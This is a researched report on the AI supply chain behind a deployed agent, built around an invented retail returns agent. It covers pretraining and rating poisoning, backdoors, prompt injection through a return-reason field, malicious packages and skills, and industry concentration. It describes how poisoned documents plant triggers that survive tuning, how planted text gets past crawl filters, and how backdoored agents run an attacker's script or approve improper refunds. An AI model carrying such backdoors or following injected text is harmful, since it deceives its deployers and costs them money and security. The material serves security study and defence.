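# The AI supply chain from foundation model to deployed agent: data, tuning and access

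## How a deployed agent is put together

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, book travel and write code. The organisation that puts an agent to work, its deployer, usually has not trained the agent's model. It takes a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, which others adapt for many uses) from one company, perhaps training examples from another, and a lot of code from public repositories, then connects the result to its own databases. The AI supply chain is all the organisations and parts behind the finished agent.

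Early machine learning had almost no supply chain. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe how a single organisation, often a single researcher, would collect the data, choose a model, train it and test it. Open datasets and paid labelling services moved some of this work outside the organisation, and the reuse of trained models moved more. The general-purpose models that spread after 2022 then made it normal to build on someone else's model. Hopkins and colleagues consider this division of labour good on the whole because it lowers costs and lets firms specialise. It also gives people outside the deploying organisation some influence over what its agent does.

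MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the attack catalogue of an American non-profit research organisation, has an entry for attacks that compromise the AI supply chain. The July 2026 version rates their maturity by target. It rates attacks on hardware as only "feasible", attacks on container registries (stores of packaged programs) as "demonstrated", and attacks on data and its annotations, software, models and the tools that agents use as "realized".

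### The returns agent

An online retailer might use an agent to handle returns. When a customer writes in the chat window that a water bottle arrived dented, the agent looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy, and either issues a refund or declines.

The retailer is invented, but *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a working example of a similar agent. It tests agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and another language model plays the customers. The agent cannot access the shop's database directly. It has 15 tools, seven of which change the database.

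The retailer's software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs. The model can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and filling in the details. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step based on everything so far. In the simulated shop, the returns tool takes an order number, the items and a payment method, and a successful call changes the order's status to "return requested". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which describes the same test environment, also lists refunds among the changes an agent can make there. A mistake or a manipulation can therefore cost money directly, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's mistake before it can do so.

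*τ²-Bench* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, includes the retail agent's policy. The agent must confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer supplies a user ID. It may serve only one customer per conversation. Before changing the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must refuse requests that violate the policy, and it hands a request over to a human only if its own tools cannot handle it.

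The model reads all of this as text, and the software enforces only part of it. If the model names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error, whatever led the model to name it. The software does not check whether the customer gave an explicit yes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without asking and still pass their test, which checks only the final state of the database and whether the customer received the necessary information. An attacker who influences the model can therefore bypass the confirmation rule but not the payment check.

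### The model and its training

The retailer first needs a model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, starts from a huge quantity of text, mostly from the public web. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. The training process then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The developer chooses which pages to collect and which to filter out but doesn't control what is on them, and anyone can publish a page. This makes poisoning possible, which means altering data so that a model trained on it, or an agent reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker may need only a small number of documents to do this.

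The retailer can inspect almost none of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores model developers each year on what they disclose, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the least disclosed subjects. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored some companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. Even so, buyers mostly can't find out what went into a model. A retailer that rents the model over the internet sees only its outputs. A retailer that downloads an open model has the weights, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes model files as large, opaque and hard to inspect, and nobody can learn how the model handles a refund request by reading billions of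 numbers.

After pretraining, the model learns from labels, which are ratings, categories or correct answers that people or other models attach to examples. The model's developer buys or collects ratings of which answers are better. The retailer may add its own labels, for instance by paying an outside firm to mark a few thousand old conversations as "refund justified" or "refund not justified". That firm and its workers then control some of what the model learns from, and MITRE lists altering labels at an outside labelling service as one way to poison a private dataset. The retailer can check its own labels by reading them and having someone else mark a sample again, but it has no access to the developer's ratings or pretraining data.

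Tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or ratings. The natural examples for an agent are traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. A trace of a product return contains the customer's message, the order lookup and its result, the refund call and the closing reply. Our retailer might collect traces from its best human staff, generate them with a stronger model or buy them, and then train its own model to produce the same steps. Whoever supplies the traces controls what goes into the tuning data, and the customers whose words appear in them also have some control, though less.

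Tuning data is one of the easier things to check because people can read the traces. The tuned model is harder to check. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a soup, which mix together, unlike Lego bricks, which can be separated again unchanged. More formally, they argue that different combinations of upstream data and training steps can yield models with the same behaviour, so nobody can work back from a finished model to what went into it.

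A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when a particular piece of text or other signal, called a trigger, is present. A backdoored returns agent might apply the policy correctly for months but approve any refund whose order notes contain a certain odd phrase. Ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor because they will not contain the phrase. Tuning can also do damage without an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues which found that tuning on harmless tasks weakened models' safety training.

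### The parts around the model

A model by itself is a file. To turn it into an agent, the retailer downloads a framework that runs the cycle of tool calls, the packages the framework depends on, and code that loads the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that agent frameworks depend on dozens of Python packages. An attacker can publish a package with a name similar to a popular one's, take over a maintainer's account, or slip malicious code into an update of a legitimate package.

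Model downloads carry similar risks. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a model repository can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that sits on top of a base model, can change the model's behaviour without altering the base weights. The retailer may not host the software itself. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a retail website that embeds another company's chatbot through an external script. A compromise of the supplier's script then reaches the shop's own pages.

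The retailer can in principle inspect open-source code, though few retailers will read dozens of packages line by line. It can also keep to one version of each package and check the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

The agent also uses two databases. The order database holds structured records, which the agent reads through tools. The policy database holds documents, often too many to fit into the model's input at once, so the agent relies on retrieval, in which software finds stored text relevant to the customer's request and places it in the input. The retailer owns both databases and can read everything in them, but some of the content comes from others. Customers enter reasons for returns, couriers add delivery notes, and sellers supply product descriptions. Some records may also carry sensitivity labels, which show who or what may read them. A wrong label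 can put a record in front of an agent that should not have received it.

Text from strangers is a problem because a language model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved records as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably prevents the model from treating a record as an instruction. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A customer can enter such text in the return-reason field of the web form that every customer uses, without a password or access to the model.

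The retailer's instructions go into a system prompt, text that its software places before every conversation. The prompt includes the returns policy and rules on tone and when to call in a human. The retailer or its platform supplier writes it. The agent may also load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, for a task such as filling in a particular courier's return form. Skills frequently come from public registries that anyone can contribute to.

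Both are mostly plain text that a person can read in minutes, so they ought to be the easiest parts to inspect. Checking them automatically is harder. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how one malicious entry in a shared registry can spread to every agent that installs community skills automatically, and adds that checking hashes does not reveal the harm. A matching hash confirms that the retailer has the file the author published, but what a model will do after reading that file depends on what the text means.

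The last part of a deployed agent is its access grants, which are permissions to read or change a system. Software usually holds a grant as a key or an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text, also called tokens, that a model processes. The returns agent needs to read orders, record returns and issue refunds through the payment provider. The retailer's administrators issue the grants and can list them, narrow them or cap the size of a refund. If an outside company runs the chat software, it may also hold the tokens, and the retailer has little ability to check how well that company protects them.

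### Changing the weights or changing the surroundings

An attacker can get an improper refund out of this agent by planting a backdoor through the tuning traces or by writing an injection into the return-reason field. The backdoor is in the model's weights, so it survives when the retailer cleans its database and rewrites its instructions, and it is copied along with the model. Removing it requires detecting it and then retraining or replacing the model. The injection does not change the weights, so deleting the record removes it, unless the agent has copied the text into a memory that it consults later.

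Running the same order record through an untampered copy of the model can also help the retailer tell the two attacks apart. An injection will probably work there too, because it exploits how language models generally process text, but a backdoor trigger will have no effect.

Attackers usually change a model's weights through its pretraining data, training labels or tuning traces, or by altering model files or adapters after training. Databases, instructions and skills change what a running model reads, and access grants limit what it may do. Downloaded software can affect any of these. A malicious package can replace the weights file, rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model, or copy the access tokens without touching the model.

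In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction more finely. They screened 186 candidate sources on attacks against agents, kept 98, and sorted the 284 distinct attacks they found by the mechanism that makes each one work. Under their scheme, an attack counts as prompt injection if it exploits the confusion between instructions and data, as memory or retrieval poisoning if it requires stored text that the agent later recalls, and as a backdoor if a trigger activates something implanted. They also stress that an attack can be activated long after it was inserted, and in a distant part of the system. A poisoned return reason takes effect only when the agent opens the order, which may be a week after the customer submitted it and on behalf of a different employee. By then, nobody would look first in the web form's log.

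Their findings on defences are less encouraging. Sources linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack in 660 pairings, but only 278 of those pairings were based on a direct assessment.

An agent's surroundings can affect the weights of a later model, at least through tuning on traces. A trace records what the agent read as well as what it did. If the retailer tunes next year's model on this year's traces, a successful injection and the refund that followed become a training example.

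### How concentrated the chain is

The returns agent draws on many suppliers, but there are few choices for the model itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers found 95 candidates by searching with language models. To qualify, a product had to act with some independence (making at least three tool calls on its own, for instance), be open to the public, require no programming skill and serve general purposes. It also had to meet at least one criterion for importance, such as having a developer worth at least a billion dollars. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents' behaviour. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but the researchers received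 substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all the agents rely on three model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini). This is a slight overstatement, since they also report that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China. Outside China, the dependence looks close to complete. A fault in one family could therefore show up in many products at once, but evaluators can also concentrate on a handful of models.

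The Index excludes products for a single domain, so it would not have covered a specialised returns agent. It does cover the platforms on which a retailer would build one. Of its 30 agents, 13 are business workflow products, including Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Public information about safety is scarcest for these products. The Index has eight safety-related fields per agent, 240 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them, including 69 of the 104 fields for workflow products. A company may still have done testing that it did not publish or that the researchers did not find.

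A business that deploys an agent through HubSpot's Breeze, for example, designs it by filling in templates, and the platform automatically selects the model, always one of OpenAI's. Staufer and colleagues call the outcome a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot foresee every way the agent will be used, and the business has no means of inspecting how the underlying model behaves.

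In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) studied organisations rather than products. They searched Google for the names of 36 large model providers together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", month by month from November 2022. This gave over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, dating up to October 2026. A language model then extracted every relationship it found between two parties and classified it by type. The resulting dataset includes about 9,700 organisations and other actors, or 4,520 after stricter filtering, which removes those with fewer than three entries, among others.

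To check the extraction, the researchers compared 50 random entries with their sources. Forty-five were correct on all five points examined, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one described a settled deal as only proposed. This supports the accuracy of the links in the map but doesn't measure how many links are missing.

Among companies with established ties, the most connected tenth account for about 80% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also measure the concentration of ties that concern models, using the standard Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares). By this measure, the model market's 1,204 companies are as concentrated as a market of about 28 equally active companies.

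Cen and colleagues warn that their rankings are skewed because the search started from 36 names, so it would find links involving those names whatever the industry looks like. The rankings also count reported relationships rather than money, and they think weighting by revenue would probably show even more concentration. Their sources are mainly in English and leave out private deals and pages behind paywalls. The map is densest around the big model providers and probably omits smaller contributors to the returns agent, such as the volunteer who maintains a Python package, the small labelling firm and the author of a courier skill, because they are unlikely to have issued press releases.

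### Why the chain is a network

Cen and colleagues represent the AI supply chain as a directed graph rather than a single line, with organisations as points and an arrow from each supplier to each of its customers. An organisation is upstream of any other that can be reached by following the arrows from it. Some paths loop back to where they started. The organisations in a loop are all upstream of one another, so the term no longer puts them in order.

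Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for a 49% stake. At the time, Scale AI was helping Google, a competitor of Meta, prepare training data. Meta also had a $10 billion contract to buy cloud computing from Google. These ties were reported in documents from June 2025 and February 2026, and any of them may have changed since.

Data also travels in loops. Hopkins and colleagues describe a language model whose customers use it to write articles, which the developer later scrapes from the web to train the next version. One likely effect is that texts become more alike. The returns agent is part of such a loop if its conversations go back to the model's developer as training data, or if the retailer tunes the model on its own traces. Poisoned text can then re-enter the training data in a form that no longer shows who wrote it.

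Loops and shared sources are hard for companies in the supply chain to see. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a company generally knows its direct suppliers and perhaps some of their suppliers, but doesn't know how the more distant ones are connected. Suppose the retailer buys tuning traces from a vendor and has a testing service check the tuned agent. If the vendor generated the traces with the same foundation model that the testing service uses as its judge, the check is less independent than it looks, and the retailer's contracts with the two companies might not mention the shared model.

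Information about models also loses accuracy as suppliers pass it on. Hopkins and colleagues studied this for one type of information, estimates of how a small change in the input would alter a model's output. Each company in a chain passes its estimate down, and the last one combines them. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of models in the chain. In simulations with small neural networks on artificial data, longer or wider chains also produced combined estimates that were further from one computed with access to the whole system. Those networks are very different from a language model, so we can infer little about how large the loss would be for the returns agent.

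Control is dispersed too. If the foundation model's developer releases an update and the agent begins to misread the returns policy, the retailer can rewrite its prompt or tune the model again, but Hopkins and colleagues warn that a downstream company may not be able to reverse an upstream change. In their study of fairness requirements, tuning could undo a choice built into the base model, though the model then did worse on other goals. If the retailer can't find an acceptable fix, it will have to switch model suppliers, and outside China it would probably choose between the other two families.

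## Pretraining data: the 250-document experiment

Because pretraining draws on the public web, an attacker can try to poison the data by publishing text online. Measuring how much text this would take is expensive because it requires training models from scratch.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) was the first study to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last after a model is tuned into a chatbot. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) and let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data. One backdoor made the model answer in gibberish, another made it repeat its confidential instructions, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another or to get a fact wrong. After tuning on clean data, every attack except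 the one for harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack lasted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

An attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens to make up 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset. Developers generally train larger models on more data, so if attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of it, each new generation of models is harder to poison than the last.

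### The 72 models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI developer Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data for each combination and ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

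Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short fixed string (the trigger) and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns to predict such documents learns to write gibberish after the trigger. It should write normally otherwise, since the rest of its training data is clean.

The measure of success was a rise in perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

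perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

or, put differently, one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. If every token has a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and random tokens are not, so gibberish scores high.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 openings of unseen texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly degraded by then. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

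The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range, and they can only partly explain it. A model trains in small steps, each using one batch of text. When poisoned documents are spread thinly, most land in different batches, so 100 documents move the model slightly towards the backdoor in roughly 100 separate steps. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of these steps to learn the backdoor. Their results support this, since models of different sizes learned it after similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they trained on in between. Clean text probably does little to undo this learning because it almost never contains the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

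### What a fixed number does to the attacker's costs

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest.

The table shows how many documents of this length an attacker would have to plant under each assumption.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents at 0.1% of the data | Documents at a fixed number |
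|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 250 |

The comparison makes the new result look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.1% figure, and their gibberish attack also worked with a hundredth of it, or about 1,500 documents for the largest model in the table. More importantly, an attacker who needs a fixed percentage of the training data has to write over 20 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, while one who needs a fixed number of documents writes the same amount for both. A larger crawl of the web also gives the attacker more places to leave those documents.

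### Language switching and tuning

Souly and colleagues had used the same gibberish attack on all 72 models, so they also tried to plant a different behaviour in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took a published copy from halfway through its training and continued the training with some texts that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, which fits the idea that models need a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

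In another test, the researchers fed Pythia batches containing only poisoned examples at three points in training: about a quarter of the way through, halfway, and near the end. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after four batches. Four batches contain about 4,000 examples, so this test supports the claim that the amount of clean data hardly matters, but not the figure of 250.

The tuning experiments needed fewer examples. The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples they needed. They also tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public tuning service, to switch languages. The success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again for datasets from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall*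 (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share when developers tune agents.

The paper's title fairly describes the number of poisoned examples needed as "near-constant". When Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to the tuning results, that number grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which rises only from about 1.9 to 2.4 as the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, made a much bigger difference. In one series with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a higher rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

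### Gibberish and small models

A model that outputs gibberish is mostly a nuisance. The returns agent would fail on any order that contained the trigger, someone would probably notice, and the retailer would not lose money on a refund. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor for harmful requests can be measured only after safety training, since an untuned model will continue almost any text. They left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

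Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then turned into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so the same backdoor would allow many different attacks.

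With 0.1% poison, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's staff would type in their normal work. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string hidden in material the agent had to read. Both figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. For example, a prompt that sets off the backdoor on only 8% of attempts would count as a success about 93% of the time. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and the poisoned models did as well as they did on ordinary capability tests.

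The 0.1% in this experiment amounted to about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare string, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the lower rate with more documents suggests that chance variation was about as large as the effect. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the poison in the 250-document experiment. It seems that 250 documents can teach a model to produce gibberish, but there is no comparable evidence that they can teach an agent to do damage.

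The effect of model size is harder to settle, because few groups can afford to pretrain large models. Even the largest of the 72 models was small by commercial standards. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack grew stronger with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. However, all three models were trained on the same amounts of clean text and poison. This suggests that larger models pick up poison more readily, but it doesn't show whether they still would with far more clean data. Souly and colleagues did vary the clean data, though only up to 260 billion tokens. Both results make it unlikely that size alone will protect commercial models, but neither shows how many documents an attack on one would take.

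### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Developers train a pretrained model further to turn it into a chatbot or an agent. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also simulated safety training by tuning the models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. They therefore do not claim to have shown an attack that would last into a finished product.

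But those examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can train against it only if ordinary safety training happens to cover the same behaviour. Ordinary safety training does teach models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why the attack that made models comply with them was the only one in the 2024 study that did not last.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived a more realistic training sequence. They tuned their models on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success. All of this data was clean, and some of it was for general safety training. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's figure was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. It was low straight after pretraining because the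 model had not yet learned the chat format, so a developer that tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

The wording of the poison seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues had written theirs as sample chats, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds as the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues compared this format with documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a manual page explaining that a certain path calls for a certain command. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the chats achieved 3.2% and the prose 92.7%. Their explanation, which they have not tested directly, is that clean tuning replaces a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a belief about the world unchanged.

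Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that a different kind of poison mostly faded. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Tuning on clean data cut the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The larger model therefore kept less of the poison, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more.

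The two results may be compatible. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which make up tuning data, whereas a backdoor's trigger almost never appears there, so tuning can leave the backdoor undisturbed. Graf and colleagues also used only 40 hand-written examples for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues used 500,000 varied documents. Graf and colleagues' study is also a useful check because it shares no authors with the three backdoor studies, all of which Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote.

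### Getting past the filters

In these experiments the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it past a crawler and filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in website comment sections would get through. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their saved copies, they replaced the real comments with short planted questions and answers, then processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters.

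Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Most attempts would take almost no effort because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, about 6,300 posted comments would be enough if the crawler later visited every page. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam protection would stop.

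This calculation is mismatched because the planted comments were plausible prose averaging under 40 words, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were many times longer and consisted largely of random tokens, which quality filters are designed to remove. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. A careful developer would therefore have a good chance of stopping the 250-document attack in its original form. Hu and colleagues' technical prose would be much harder to filter out because it looks like the documentation a developer wants to keep.

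### Attempts to seed the web

Poison Fountain, a campaign against the AI industry, is already trying to influence models this way. It asks website owners to embed links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that this data includes computer code with subtle logical errors, and that research on data poisoning inspired the campaign. Futurism cites an anonymous source who claims that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. Neither outlet reports a measured effect on any model.

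The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is a bigger operation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined the network's reach in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) and considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape what language models write. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This shows that the text has reached an archive that developers use, but not that it has changed a model. To look for traces in a model's weights, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The lab could not run this test on most of Pravda's output because it was published after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

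The same test produced mixed results for older material. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Even the RT result shows only memorisation, and a model can recite an article without repeating its slant in other answers. DFRLab nevertheless writes that training data "has already been compromised" and cites the 250-document experiment as evidence that so few documents can compromise a large model's answers. That experiment showed models producing gibberish after a trigger, which is little evidence about propaganda.

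The best evidence that text on the web changes models' political answers concerns text that was probably not written for models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with CulturaX, an open training dataset. They found that 3.1 million CulturaX documents overlapped extensively with these articles. That is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They then further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

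The researchers could not retrain commercial models, but they found that several could complete distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time. Messing, a co-author, later found higher rates in newer models. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone, and they believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Their work is therefore good evidence that state media influences models, but not that anyone has deliberately attacked them.

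When false information appears in a chatbot's answers soon after it is published, pretraining is usually not the cause. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. No developer pretrains and releases a model in a day, so the chatbots must have found the page through web search and read it while answering. The page had poisoned their retrieval, which a developer can fix by blocking the site.

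## Data tagging: ratings that train the model and labels that restrict access

An agent depends on two kinds of tags. Training labels mark which answers are good, for instance by rating one reply to a customer above another, and the model learns from them. Sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential" on an email, determine which records the agent may read. An attacker who can edit these tags may only have to change a tag on genuine text, whereas poisoning pretraining data requires writing documents and getting them past filters.

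### From a rater's choice to a changed model

It is hard to write a rule for what makes a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences. A rater reads a prompt and two answers from the model and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score called the reward.

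For two answers A and B with rewards r_A and r_B, the standard formula for the rater's choice is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives the answer with the higher reward 80%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of −ln P over all comparisons, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose.

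Suppose a customer asks the returns agent for a refund two months after the deadline. Answer A politely declines, and answer B grants the refund. Ten raters compare the two, and eight choose A. The formula fits these votes best when it gives A an 80% chance, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in A's favour. Now suppose someone flips four of the eight votes for A, one more than needed for a tie. A then has four votes to B's six, so the best-fitting probability falls to 40% and the gap becomes −0.41, which gives the improper refund the higher reward.

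A real reward model generalises across pairs of answers rather than keeping a separate tally for each, so flipped votes on one late-refund request also affect its scores for similar requests.

In the last stage, the reward model takes the raters' place. The language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that training maximises

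reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. Without the penalty, the model can end up giving only a few odd answers that happen to score well. With the four flipped votes, this stage would make the returns agent more likely to grant late refunds, although its written policy still forbids them.

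### A secret word in the ratings

In the refund example, the attacker had to outvote the honest raters. A trigger, such as a secret word in the prompt, makes this unnecessary because honest raters don't use it, so none of their votes contradict the attacker's. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests an attack in which the attacker is a rater who writes prompts asking for something harmful, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as better.

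They simulated this rater with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the more harmless of two answers. In a random part of it, they added the secret word and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, based on Meta's Llama 2, and measured how often these scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in test conversations.

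| Share of comparisons poisoned | 7 billion, no secret word | 7 billion, secret word | 13 billion, secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 comparisons), the reward models already tended to score the harmful answer higher when the word appeared. When the word was absent, they did as well as before, so a developer who tested them on ordinary conversations would not have noticed the poisoning.

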